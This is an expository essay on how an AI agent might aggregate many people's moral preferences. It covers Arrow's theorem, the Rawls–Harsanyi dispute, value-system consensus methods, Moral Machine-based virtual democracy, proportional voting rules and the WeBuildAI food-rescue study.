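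Designers can rescale everyone's utilities so that each person's worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1. Doubling Cleo's numbers then has no effect. But rescaling treats everyone's stakes as equal, even if Cleo could lose her home and Ann could at worst be delayed ten minutes. It also makes the result depend on which options are included. Adding an option that is terrible for Ann would squeeze her other utilities together near 1 and reduce her influence on the choice among them.

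In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi agreed that this kind of rescaling is arbitrary but still defended comparing utility between people. He argued that the same psychological laws govern everyone's preferences, so if I had your biology and life history, I would have your tastes too. I can therefore compare your utility with mine by comparing how well off I would be in your place, with your tastes, with how well off I am now. We make rough judgements like this whenever we decide which friend needs our time more.

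Harsanyi's argument defines what a comparison between people means but gives an agent no method for making one. An agent with only each person's answers to a few dozen questions lacks their life histories. It would need other evidence about what people have at stake, such as their health or income, and someone would have to decide how much weight to give that evidence.

### Arrow's theorem

Rules that use only rankings avoid comparing utilities but have problems of their own. Suppose Ann now ranks the options X, Y, Z, while Ben ranks them Y, Z, X and Cleo ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so the majority preferences form a cycle and no option wins.

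The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule based on rankings escapes all such difficulties. If there are at least three options and at least two people, no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective ranking can meet all of these conditions:

1. It works for every possible set of individual rankings.
2. It ranks all the options, with ties allowed but no cycles.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
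4. The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on any third option (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
5. There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always become the collective ones.

Majority rule fails the second condition, and the Borda count fails the fourth. If three people rank three options A, B, C and two people rank them B, C, A, then with two points for each first place and one for each second, B wins with 7 points, against 6 for A and 2 for C. But if C drops out, A beats B by three votes to two. C's presence therefore changes the winner, even though all five voters prefer B to C.

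The same example shows that the Borda count can reward strategic reporting. If the two people in the minority really prefer A to C, their honest ballots would be B, A, C, and A would win by 8 points to 7. By falsely putting A last, they get B elected. Other ranking rules can be manipulated too. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if a rule picks a single winner from rankings and at least three options can win, the rule is either a dictatorship or sometimes rewards a false ballot.

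The utilitarian sum, maximin, leximin and Nash welfare avoid Arrow's impossibility result by using utilities instead of rankings. But Sen showed that the impossibility remains if each person's scale can start anywhere and have a unit of any size. The agent therefore also needs something that gives the numbers meaning across people, such as a common unit, common levels or a meaningful zero. This is the problem of Cleo's scale. Proportionality avoids Arrow's result in a different way, by dividing decisions among groups instead of producing one collective ranking.

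A designer can also give up the first condition and use a rule that works only for certain patterns of preference. If the options lie on a line, as speed limits do, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their own ideal on either side, majority preferences don't form cycles. In *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022) studied a similar restriction for agents that describe preferences with random utility models. Without restrictions, several well-known voting rules can select an option and leave out another that a majority prefers. But Fioravanti and colleagues proved that many voting rules select the same option when the models rule out cycles. A designer can then cite the good properties of all these rules to defend one decision.

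That is useful, but the proposed agent summarizes all the voters in a single model before the vote, so Cleo's disagreement with the others has already gone into that summary. Agreement among the voting rules doesn't show that the summary is fair to her.

### Harsanyi and Rawls behind the veil of ignorance

Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both tried to work out which rule is just by asking what people would choose if they didn't know who they were going to be. Rawls called this the original position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the people in it are behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about psychology and economics but nothing about their own talents, social position or idea of a good life, so nobody can tilt the rules in their own favour. Harsanyi had used much the same idea in the 1950s, before Rawls, and reached the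 opposite conclusion.

| Step | Harsanyi | Rawls |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a choice fair | The chooser ignores their own position | The choosers don't know their own position |
| How likely each position is | Equally likely: 1/n for each of n people | There is no basis for assigning probabilities |
| How a rational person chooses | By the highest expected utility | By the best worst outcome |
| What counts | Each person's utility, judged by that person's own tastes | Basic liberties first, then opportunities, then income, wealth and powers |
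| Result | The highest average utility | Equal liberties, fair opportunity, and inequalities only where they most benefit the worst-off |

Harsanyi's conclusion follows from arithmetic. A person with an equal chance of becoming Ann, Ben or Cleo has an expected utility of (10 + 9 + 1)/3, or about 6.7, under X, compared with 6 under Y and 5 under Z. Expected utility behind the veil equals the average utility in society, and for a fixed number of people the option with the highest average also has the highest sum. Someone who follows maximin would instead choose Z, in case they turn out to be Cleo.

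The two arguments differ on probability. Harsanyi reports that Rawls accepted equal probabilities as reasonable if people use probabilities at all, but objected to using any without evidence. Rawls also thought people could more easily justify a cautious choice to their descendants. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he named three circumstances that favour maximin: the choosers can't estimate probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and the alternatives could have intolerable outcomes.

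Harsanyi replied that nobody can avoid probabilities, because every choice implies some. Suppose you can choose between getting $100 if a candidate wins an election and getting $100 if the candidate loses. Whichever you choose, you act as if that outcome were at least as likely as the other. Similarly, a person who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were almost certain, and Harsanyi saw no reason to expect to be the worst-off person in society.

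The main objection to maximin is that it allows a tiny benefit to the worst-off person to outweigh any loss to others. In one of Harsanyi's examples, two patients have pneumonia and there is enough antibiotic for only one. The first is otherwise healthy and would recover fully. The second has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer. Under maximin, the drug goes to the second patient, who is worse off. Maximin also works badly as a guide to personal choices. Someone in New York with a dull job offer there and an excellent one in Chicago would have to take the dull one because the flight to Chicago might crash, however small the risk.

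Rawls had a partial answer to the medical example. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that his principles are primarily for a society's basic institutions, such as its constitution and economic system. A doctor's choice between two patients is not a choice about such institutions. For the same reason, designers who have built agents that apply maximin to individual decisions cannot simply borrow Rawls's argument for doing so. The numbers in such agents also usually stand for utility, whereas Rawls was concerned with liberties, opportunities and resources.

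Harsanyi's examples also do not answer part of Rawls's case. Rawls thought that giving priority to whoever benefits most treats the others merely as means. Harsanyi objected that refusing someone a scarce drug is not using that person, and that giving absolute priority to one person's minor need would treat everyone else as a means in the same sense. This reply is convincing when the need is minor, but less so when X leaves Cleo with almost nothing so that Ann can have 10 instead of 8.

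That case leads to the main objection to Harsanyi. A person may sensibly accept a bad year in return for two good ones, because they get the benefit themselves. Harsanyi's chooser accepts a bad life as Cleo in return for good lives as Ann and Ben, but once the veil lifts, Cleo is a separate person who gets none of their gains. Rawls objected that utilitarianism treats a society's choice as if it were one person's, and so fails to account for the fact that people are separate.

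Rawls also objected to Harsanyi's utilities, which are the kind economists infer from a person's choices between gambles. He saw no reason why a taste for gambling should affect what justice requires. Harsanyi answered that these choices show how much people want things. Someone who pays $5 for a 1-in-1,000 chance of $1,000 must want the $1,000 at least 1,000 times as much as the $5. But the person may also enjoy the thrill of a lottery, in which case the inferred utility reflects both that enjoyment and the desire for the money.

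*The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* (Moehler, 2018) argues that the disagreement is about morality, though people often mistake it for a technical one about decision theory. Harsanyi's equal probabilities express an ideal of impersonality, while Rawls's refusal to use probabilities expresses autonomy and reciprocity. Rawls's description of the maximin rule as "a heuristic device for arranging the arguments", quoted in Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and the original position*, fits this reading. If Moehler is right, working out how a rational gambler would behave isn't enough to show a designer which rule is just, because the designer first has to decide what kind of impartiality the agent owes people.

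### One parameter from utilitarian to egalitarian

Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, leave that decision to whoever uses their method. The method combines people's value systems instead of their preferences between options. Each value system has two parts: how the person ranks or weights the values, and how far the person thinks each option promotes each value. The method combines each part separately by looking for the consensus that minimizes this distance:

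Uₚ = (Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ · |Tᵢⱼ − Tⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here Tᵢⱼ is the number that person i gives to item j, Tⱼ is the consensus number, and wᵢ is the person's influence. The parameter p determines how much large gaps matter compared with small ones. Suppose five people with equal influence rate something 0, 0, 1, 2 and 10. With p = 1, the consensus is the median, 1, and it would stay there even if the last person had said 100. With p = 2, it is the mean, 2.6. As p grows without limit, only the largest gap matters, and the consensus approaches 5, halfway between the extremes.

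Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian and p = ∞ egalitarian. Here, a person's utility depends on how close the consensus is to their own values, not on whether the resulting decision is good for them. The method also compares people with one another, because it treats a gap of one point as equally bad for everyone.

The first test used data from 795 residents of Súdwest-Fryslân, a municipality in the Netherlands. In 2020, they had divided 100 points among six energy policies and explained their choices in writing. Other researchers had used these answers to estimate how each resident ranked five values. The table shows each value's place in the consensus ranking, where 1 would be the most important.

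| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Going from p = 1 to p = ∞ reduced the largest gap between a resident's ranking and the consensus from three places to two, while the average gap grew by only 8%. This seems good for residents with unusual views, but the largest gap shrinks because the egalitarian consensus ranks all five values as equally important, which gives a policymaker no guidance.

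The results were even less informative about which values each policy promotes. With p = 1, the consensus was that no policy promotes any value, because no link between a policy and a value had majority support. The most popular link, between leadership and a policy of letting the municipality take charge, had 45.2% support. With p = ∞, every link got exactly 0.5, since at least one resident had affirmed it and at least one had not. Only intermediate settings of p preserved any information about what residents thought. This is partly because the data were yes-or-no, but the example shows that a rule that sounds just can produce an uninformative result.

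The second test treated 34 European countries as individuals. Lera-Leri and colleagues used survey data on two values, religiosity and permissiveness, and on attitudes to divorce and homosexual couples as parents. A country's weight for religiosity was the share of its people who consider religion important. In the table, a consensus above 0.5 ranks religiosity above permissiveness.

| p | Countries count equally | Countries count by population |
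|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

When countries are weighted by population, moving from p = 2 to p = 3 reverses the order of the two values. The egalitarian figure of 0.58 is the midpoint between Georgia, at 0.94, and Czechia, at 0.22. Population has no effect on it, even though Germany has more than 20 times as many people as Georgia. This version also doesn't protect minorities within a country, such as religious Czechs or secular Georgians, because the method starts with national figures that already combine their preferences with everyone else's.

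The effect of a given p also depends on the data. In the Dutch case, the consensus was equally far from the two extremes at about p = 3 and became practically egalitarian at 13 to 15. In the European case, it was equally far from both between 2 and 3 and practically egalitarian by 6 or 7. Lera-Leri and colleagues therefore advise decision-makers to plot the distance from the consensus to each extreme before choosing p. The plots show how p affects the consensus, but the decision-maker still needs a moral reason for choosing a particular value.

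### Do the parts add up to a fair decision?

Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, object that Lera-Leri and colleagues wanted a method computers could run and did not study its formal properties. A second version of the paper, *Finding Our Moral Values* (2025), objects that they did not study the method's ethical properties and adds that nobody has described which uses it suits best.

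The criticism is partly unfair. Lera-Leri and colleagues chose their distance function because earlier work had studied its properties, such as treating all people alike and all options alike. But that work examined the function on its own, and its ethical interpretation covered only p = 1 and p = ∞. Even if each half of the method has good properties, an agent that combines them may still make a bad decision.

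An agent that follows the consensus can choose a plan that everyone likes less. Suppose Ann and Ben are comparing plans A and B. Ann gives safety 90% of the weight and freedom 10%, and she thinks plan A is perfect for safety (1) and useless for freedom (0). Ben gives freedom 90% and safety 10%, and he thinks plan A is perfect for freedom and useless for safety. Both rate plan B at 0.6 on each value. Using a weighted sum, each scores plan A at 0.9 and plan B at 0.6. For any p above 1, the consensus gives the two values equal weight and rates plan A at 0.5 on both. Plan A then scores 0.5 and plan B 0.6, so the agent chooses plan B, although Ann and Ben both prefer plan A.

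The method therefore fails Arrow's third condition, unanimity, when people differ both in their priorities and in how they interpret the values. Abia and colleagues suggest a remedy, which they call minimal decision divergence in the second version. The agent would look for a value system that produces decisions as close as possible to those each person's own values would produce. In the example, it would have to choose plan A. The researchers have not yet built such a method, and they warn that it may take too much computation.

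*Finding Our Moral Values* also recommends values of p for participatory budgets, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. It suggests p = 1 when turnout is high and representative, and p = ∞ for projects that matter greatly to a few people, such as replacing stairs with ramps. An intermediate p could partly correct for low turnout among poorer residents. This advice assumes that the people who most need protection are also those whose values are furthest from everyone else's. But wheelchair users may have ordinary values, and the person with the most unusual values may be rich. To protect the worst-off, an agent needs to know both how much people disagree with the consensus and how its decisions affect them.

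### Several agreements instead of one

If no single consensus represents people well, an agent can look for several. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) give each person a limit on how far an agreement may depart from their own values. Two people are connected if the difference between their values is within both their limits. In each round, people move toward the positions of those they are connected to, while their original values pull them back, most strongly on the values they care about most. A connection breaks when the gap becomes too large, and each group that remains connected settles on its own value system.

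Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on the same two sources, which cover 876 Dutch residents and 36 countries. With the tightest limits, the residents formed 45 groups, many with only one member. Looser limits gave eight groups, then three, then one. With eight groups, the policy of becoming an energy provider for the whole country ranked first in one group and last in another, a conflict that a single consensus would have hidden. At the middle setting, the countries split into two groups, one mainly Eastern European but including Italy and Portugal, and the other mainly Western European.

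People's values were generally closer to their group's agreement than to the single consensus of Lera-Leri and colleagues. Some improvement was inevitable, because a group of one fits its member perfectly. The limits also came from the statistical spread of people's values, so the tests don't show how far real residents would be willing to compromise. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also describe a society by the value systems of several groups, but they require a shared understanding of what the values mean, so that the groups' priorities can be compared.

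Separate agreements are useful when each group can have its own policy, for example if different parts of a municipality can produce energy in different ways. If one decision applies to everyone, the agent still needs a rule for combining the groups' preferences, and it must decide whether a group of 500 should count for more than a group of one.

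## Can learned models of many people vote on what an agent does?

An agent that has a split second to act cannot ask people to vote. It could learn a model of each person's preferences in advance and let the models vote, an approach that researchers call virtual democracy. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) applied it to a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car would use the system only when it had no technical way to avoid the accident and the law left the choice open.

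### From 18 million answers to one set of weights

The system has four steps: collecting answers, learning a model of each voter, summarizing the models and voting.

The answers came from the Moral Machine, a website created at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Visitors see a car with failed brakes and choose which of two outcomes they prefer. In one dilemma, either the car hits pedestrians crossing on a green light, including a female doctor and a cat, or its passengers die, including a male executive, an elderly couple and a girl. Each session has 13 dilemmas. Noothigattu and colleagues had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 visitors, or about 14 each.

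Twenty-three features describe each outcome. One records whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and another whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Twenty more count the victims of each type, such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs, and the last is the total number of victims. For each visitor, the program fitted a Thurstone–Mosteller model by finding the 23 weights that made the visitor's choices most probable.

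In an emergency, a car has no time to run 1.3 million models, so the system combines them beforehand by averaging each weight across all visitors. When the car must decide, the average model gives the probability of every possible ranking of the available options. The system treats each probability as the share of voters who hold that ranking, then applies a voting rule.

The researchers tested learning and averaging separately. To test learning, they checked how often the learned models led to the same winner as the simulated voters' true preferences. To test averaging, they checked how often the average model picked the same winner as a Borda count over the individual models.

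| Step | Voters | Set-up | Same winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 20 simulated | 10 features, 30 answers each | 84.3% |
| Learning | 20 simulated | 10 features, 100 answers each | 92.4% |
| Learning | 20 simulated | 20 features, 30 answers each | 74.6% |
| Learning | 20 simulated | 20 features, 100 answers each | 88.2% |
| Averaging | Simulated | 5 options | Up to 93.9% |
| Averaging | Moral Machine | 2 options | 98.2% |
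| Averaging | Moral Machine | 10 options | 95.1% |

The high figures for the Moral Machine show that averaging loses little of what is in the individual models, but not that those models are right. The researchers could not test the learning step on the real data, because nobody knows what 1.3 million people would have decided together. In the simulations, accuracy fell when there were more features or fewer answers, which is not encouraging because the real models had 23 features and only about 14 answers each. With so few answers, many different sets of weights usually fit a visitor's choices perfectly.

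Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and expect much of the error to cancel out in the average. They also point to later work that improved predictions by assuming that visitors' weights come from a common distribution, so that each model could draw on everyone's answers. The food-rescue system that some of them helped build instead used answers from a few dozen people, who were asked many more questions.

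### Why the voting rules agree

The choice of voting rule makes almost no difference in this system. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that all common rules select the same winner when applied to the average model.

In that model, each option has an average utility plus noise, and the noise has the same spread for every option. Suppose A has a higher average utility than B. Any ranking with A above B is then at least as likely as the same ranking with the two swapped. A voting rule could therefore accept B and reject A only if it favoured some voters or options over others, or if ranking an option higher could make it lose. The Borda count and plurality, which counts only first places, have neither flaw, so both accept the option with the highest average utility, as do the other common rules.

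The car can also choose without a vote by multiplying each option's features by the average weights, adding up the results and taking the option with the highest total. This is equivalent to the utilitarian sum, because averaging people's weights ranks the options the same way as adding up their utilities. It therefore has the same difficulty with comparing people's scales.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo must choose between A and B:

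| | Utility of A minus utility of B | Predicted chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.2 | 58% |
| Ben | 0.2 | 58% |
| Cleo | −1.0 | 16% |
| Average model | −0.2 | 42% |

Ann and Ben lean toward A, so A would win a majority vote among the three. But B has the higher utility in the average model, so every common rule accepts B. That may be right if Cleo cares more than the others, but her larger utilities may only mean that she chooses more consistently. Noothigattu and colleagues raise a similar objection to the kidney study by Freedman and colleagues. They write that if people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that the young patient is worth nine times as much to society. But their own averaging step also treats consistent choices as strong preferences.

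The accuracy test would not count this case as an error, because B also wins under the test's benchmark. The benchmark draws a random person and then a random ranking from that person's model, and that ranking favours A only 44% of the time.

The voting rules agree because averaging has already reduced people's disagreements to one opinion with noise around it. This also explains the paper's result that, with the average model, dropping an unpopular option cannot change the winner, although it did in the last section's Borda example.

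Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that a mixture of several models might represent the voters more accurately than a single average. A mixture would preserve some of the voters' disagreement, but their proof would no longer apply, and the designer would again have to choose a voting rule.

### How much a minority gets

Averaging favoured Cleo because her utilities were far apart. If everyone's weights have the same overall size, averaging favours the majority instead, and by more than its share of the population justifies. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) showed this in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* for a population with two groups. Members of each group have identical preferences, and the minority is a share α < 1/2 of the population.

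A person's weights form a preference vector, which can be pictured as an arrow with one dimension per feature. Only its direction affects how the person ranks options, so Feffer and colleagues give every arrow a length of 1. The minority's share of disputed cases then follows in four steps:

1. A person prefers one option to another if the difference between the options points to the same side as the person's arrow, meaning at an angle of less than 90 degrees to it.
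2. Assume that the differences are equally likely to point in every direction. Two arrows at an angle φ then disagree about a share φ/180° of all pairs of options.
3. The average arrow lies between those of the two groups. Whenever it disagrees with the majority, it must agree with the minority, because there are only two possible answers.
4. The minority therefore wins this share of the disputed cases:

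minority's share = (angle between average and majority) / (angle between minority and majority)

If β is the angle between the average and the majority, trigonometry gives:

tan β = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)

For a 30% minority at 90 degrees to the majority, tan β is 0.3/0.7, so β is 23.2 degrees and the minority wins 23.2/90, or about 26%, of the disputed cases. At 150 degrees, tan β is 0.15/0.44, so β is 18.8 degrees and the minority wins 18.8/150, or about 12.5%.

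| Angle between groups | Share of all cases in dispute | Angle from majority to average | Disputes won by a 30% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 8.9° | 29.6% |
| 60° | 33% | 17.0° | 28.3% |
| 90° | 50% | 23.2° | 25.8% |
| 120° | 67% | 25.3° | 21.1% |
| 150° | 83% | 18.8° | 12.5% |
| 170° | 94% | 7.3° | 4.3% |
| 180° | 100% | 0° | 0% |

The minority does worst when the groups disagree most. When the groups' arrows are 150 degrees apart, they disagree about 833 of every 1,000 dilemmas. The minority gets its way in about 104 of these, although a proportional share would be 250. This is because opposing weights cancel out. If the groups want exactly opposite things, the minority shortens the majority's arrow but doesn't turn it, and only the arrow's direction affects decisions.

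The exact percentages depend on differences between options pointing in every direction equally often, which is unlikely in real dilemmas. But the cancellation doesn't depend on an even distribution, so exact opposites would still lose every dispute.

### What happens if people report strategically

These figures assume everyone reports honestly. Feffer and colleagues also asked what would happen if each group reported whatever vector served it best. They looked for pure-strategy equilibria, in which each group reports one definite vector and neither could do better by changing its report alone.

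Whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the opposite direction until the average matches the majority's true preferences. If the average did not match them, the majority would want to change its report, so the reports would not be in equilibrium. The majority therefore wins every disputed case in every pure-strategy equilibrium.

When a 30% minority's preferences are at 90 degrees to the majority's, the minority's best report happens to be honest. The majority then reports a vector rotated 25.4 degrees from its true preferences, away from the minority. This cancels the minority's pull on the average, and the share of disputes the minority wins falls from 26% to zero. At 150 degrees, that share falls from 12.5% to zero.

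An equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups is below a limit:

limit = 180° − arcsin(α / (1 − α))

The limit is 154.6 degrees for a 30% minority and about 125 degrees for a 45% minority. Above the limit, at least one group always has a reason to change its report, so the policy never settles. Groups that are nearly equal in size and strongly opposed are therefore the least likely to reach a stable result.

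Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group could manipulate the result without conspiring, because each person needs to know only the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average. Visitors to the Moral Machine probably had neither the knowledge nor a motive to manipulate a future car's decisions. The risk would be greater if people knew that their answers controlled real vehicles, since a campaign group could publish advice on how to answer. In the original system, where arrows can have different lengths, a voter could also gain influence by answering with perfect consistency.

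### Medians and lotteries

Medians are a natural remedy because a few extreme reports hardly move them. A coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each weight separately. Feffer and colleagues found that it gives nobody a reason to lie in the two-group case. But more than half of the voters belong to the majority, so the middle value of every weight is the majority's, and the minority loses every dispute even when everybody is honest. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, also equals the majority's vector here, and in general it can reward false reports.

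Drawing one person at random as the "dictator" and following that person's preferences solves both problems. Nobody gains by lying, because a false report matters only if the liar is drawn, and then it leads to decisions the liar doesn't want. A 30% minority also has a 30% chance that the dictator is one of its members. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule out this method because the dictator is chosen at random rather than fixed by the rule.

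The drawback is that the method ignores everyone except the person drawn. If a manufacturer drew one person for all its cars, the minority would have a 30% chance of controlling every decision and would otherwise control none. A new draw for each accident would let the minority decide about 30% of the disputes, but two identical accidents could then end differently, for no reason the victims' families would accept. People with monstrous views would also decide some cases. Feffer and colleagues consider the method proportional and honest but doubt that it suits important decisions, and they recommend that people also deliberate with one another.

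### Giving groups their share over time

A voting rule that tracks past decisions can give minorities a share of the decisions without a lottery. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) studies rules for voters who approve one or more options in each of many rounds. The paper's basic requirement is that if 30% of voters have an option they all approve in every round, about 30% of the decisions should go to options that members of that group approve.

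One of their rules, the Method of Equal Shares, gives each voter the same budget. Suppose ten people make ten decisions, and seven of them always disagree with the other three. Each person starts with 1 unit of money, and each decision costs 1 unit, which the supporters of the winning option split equally. The rule picks the option that costs each supporter least. The majority wins the first seven decisions, paying 1/7 each time per person, and then has no money left. The minority wins the last three, paying 1/3 each time per person. The Method of Equal Shares requires knowing the number of decisions in advance. Another of their rules, Sequential Phragmén, doesn't, so it would suit an agent that keeps meeting new dilemmas.

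Chandak and colleagues tried these rules on the Moral Machine data. They trained a model for each of 197 countries and had the models vote in 100 rounds, each with 100 options generated to produce disagreement. They then trained one combined model on 100 responses from each country. The combined model made the same choice as ordinary approval voting, in which the most popular option always wins, in 84% of rounds. Pooling equal amounts of data from every country therefore did not produce a proportional compromise. The proportional rules spread satisfaction much more evenly among countries.

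In ballots from the 2022 elections in Colorado and in Shasta County, California, a proportional rule that considers all the decisions together made voters' satisfaction more equal, with almost no loss in the average. But people can still gain by lying under any of these rules. Under the Method of Equal Shares, for example, a voter who hides their support for an option that will win anyway keeps more of their voting budget for later rounds. Chandak and colleagues point out that no proportional rule in their setting can rule this out.

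Missed votes are another problem for decisions made over time. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) proposes artificial delegates that learn an absent voter's weights from their past approvals and predict what that voter would approve now. This could protect people who miss an occasional vote, but the delegates would have the least data on people who rarely vote.

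### One fixed rule that is proportional

The rules described so far make decisions that depend on who won before. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, found a way to give groups a proportional share with a single fixed set of weights. Their method, the angular mean, minimizes the squared angles to people's vectors, whereas ordinary averaging minimizes the squared straight-line distances.

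With two groups, the angular mean for a 30% minority lies 30% of the way from the majority to the minority. If the groups are 150 degrees apart, the mean is 45 degrees from the majority instead of 18.8, so the minority wins 30% of the disputes instead of 12.5%.

For any number of groups, Baharav and colleagues proved that a group that makes up a share α of the population will, over time, agree with at least a share α of the pairwise rankings, again assuming that options vary evenly in all directions. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it counts all pairs, including those that nobody disputes. Two groups whose preferences are at 90 degrees to each other agree on about half of all pairs, so an agent that always obeyed the majority would still agree with a 30% minority about half the time, which is more than the guarantee requires.

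A proportional compromise can also be strange. Suppose the majority cares only about protecting pedestrians, with a weight of 1. The minority wants to protect passengers, so it gives pedestrians a weight of −0.98 and sparing the young a weight of 0.17. The angle between the two groups' weights is 170 degrees, and their angular mean gives pedestrians 0.63 and youth 0.78. The minority gets its way in 30% of the disputes because the car now gives the most weight to age, which matters little to the minority and not at all to the majority.

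Baharav and colleagues tested five rules on the preference vectors of 137 voters from the Moral Machine data. The choice of rule made practically no difference. The vectors were only 21 degrees apart on average, and the angular mean was within 0.03 degrees of the ordinary average.

To create more disagreement, the researchers kept only the two features that made the angles between voters vary most. Each voter was entitled to agree with 1/137 of the rankings of pairs, or about 0.7%. The table shows how the worst-off voter fared under each rule.

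| Rule | Agreement as a multiple of the voter's entitlement | Share of pairs on which the voter agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.4 | 0.3% |
| Geometric median | 0.9 | 0.7% |
| Angular mean | 1.9 | 1.4% |
| Borda count | 4.5 | 3.3% |
| Proportional Sequential Borda | 30 | 22% |

The angular mean gave every voter at least the entitlement, but a voter who agrees with 1.4% of the rankings might not feel represented. Proportional Sequential Borda did far better. It ranks ten options at a time and reduces voters' influence after they help an option win a place, so its weights can change along the way. The ordinary Borda count also beat the angular mean here, although it often fell below the entitlement when Baharav and colleagues selected small groups of voters with sharply opposed views.

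Proportional rules suit decisions such as which charity receives this month's donation, because a group that loses now can win later. They suit car accidents much less well, because a pedestrian who dies in one accident gains nothing if the voters who lost that vote win the next. A rule that keeps track of past decisions would also make a pedestrian's survival depend on who won earlier votes.

### Whose answers, and to what question?

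The Moral Machine's visitors chose to take part and were not selected to represent the world's population. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), the main study of the website's results, covers 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. It had demographic information for about 586,000 of the 2.3 million people in the sample, and only 27% of those were women. Edmond Awad, who led the study, told PBS that the sample lacked diversity (*In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians?*). People needed electricity and internet access to take part, and large areas of Africa, South America, Asia and the Middle East had no participants.

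A plain average over visitors also gives more influence to countries with more visitors. This matters because preferences varied between regions. Participants in a cluster of East Asian and Islamic countries, for example, had a weaker preference for sparing the young than those elsewhere. A designer can give each country equal weight, as Chandak and colleagues did when they trained their combined model, but no weighting can recover the views of people who never saw the website.

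The form of the questions may also have distorted the answers. Visitors had to pick one of two groups, so someone who thought that age or gender should not count had no direct way to say so. Fleischfresser reports in *How morally egalitarian are we?* that later researchers suggested people are more egalitarian than the study implied.

The dilemmas also differ from ordinary driving. Visitors to the website know exactly who will die, while a real car has to deal with probabilities and injuries of varying severity. Noothigattu and colleagues admit that their data include neither. Most ethical choices on the road involve small risks, such as how much room to leave a cyclist when a truck is coming the other way. A visitor who would sacrifice one passenger to save five pedestrians hasn't said how much extra risk passengers should accept to make a cyclist slightly safer. A car could multiply the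 learned weights by probabilities, but no visitor has judged whether the results are acceptable.

The website also supplies facts that a car would rarely know and perhaps should not use, such as whether a pedestrian is a doctor. Noothigattu and colleagues question whether gender and profession should help determine who lives. A designer could set the weights on those traits to zero, but that would overrule the voters on moral grounds. The researchers propose adding ethical and legal principles to the system over time and using the vote only where those principles don't settle the matter.

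## What happened when stakeholders designed an allocation algorithm?

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried the Moral Machine's approach with people who, unlike its visitors, would be affected by the results. They also questioned participants at much greater length. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh. When a shop or canteen has surplus food, one of the nonprofit's dispatchers chooses a charity to receive it, such as a food pantry or shelter, and a volunteer drives it there.

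On a busy day, each dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations and often chose charities that came easily to mind. As a result, 20% of the charities received 70% of the donations. 412 Food Rescue wanted software that would lighten the dispatchers' work and share the food more equitably. But sharing food equitably can mean longer journeys for volunteers, because donors are often in wealthier areas, where the nearest charities may serve clients who need the food less.

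The project lasted a year and produced 23 models: three from staff, eight from charities, six from volunteers (one by a married couple) and six from donors. Fifteen participants completed every individual session. All but one of the participants were white. None were clients of the charities, the people who eat the food, so charity staff spoke for them. Lee and colleagues explain that clients knew little about how food rescue works and that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them.

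### Building a model of one's own views

Participants judged charities by eight factors, which the researchers had drawn from earlier interviews with stakeholders:

- the volunteer's travel time
- the charity's number of clients
- income, poverty and access to fresh food in the clients' neighbourhood (three factors)
- the time since the charity's last donation
- its number of donations in the past three months
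- the type of food

In the first session, each participant made 40 to 50 choices between pairs of imaginary charities, and a program fitted a Thurstone–Mosteller model to the answers. In the second, participants wrote their own rules by giving points for each factor. Thirteen then made another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain the learned model. Finally, the researchers showed participants graphs of both models without saying which was which, and went through the cases where the models disagreed. Ten of the 15 chose the learned model and five chose their own rules.

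Across the 14 participants with full data, the learned models correctly predicted an average of 83% of answers to new comparisons, and the written rules 78%. The learned models had an advantage because many participants had retrained them last, so they reflected more recent thinking. A designer who kept whichever model was more accurate would have overruled the director of a shelter. He chose his own rules, which predicted 76% of his answers, over a learned model that predicted 90%, because he thought a policy should follow from principles and didn't trust his case-by-case answers.

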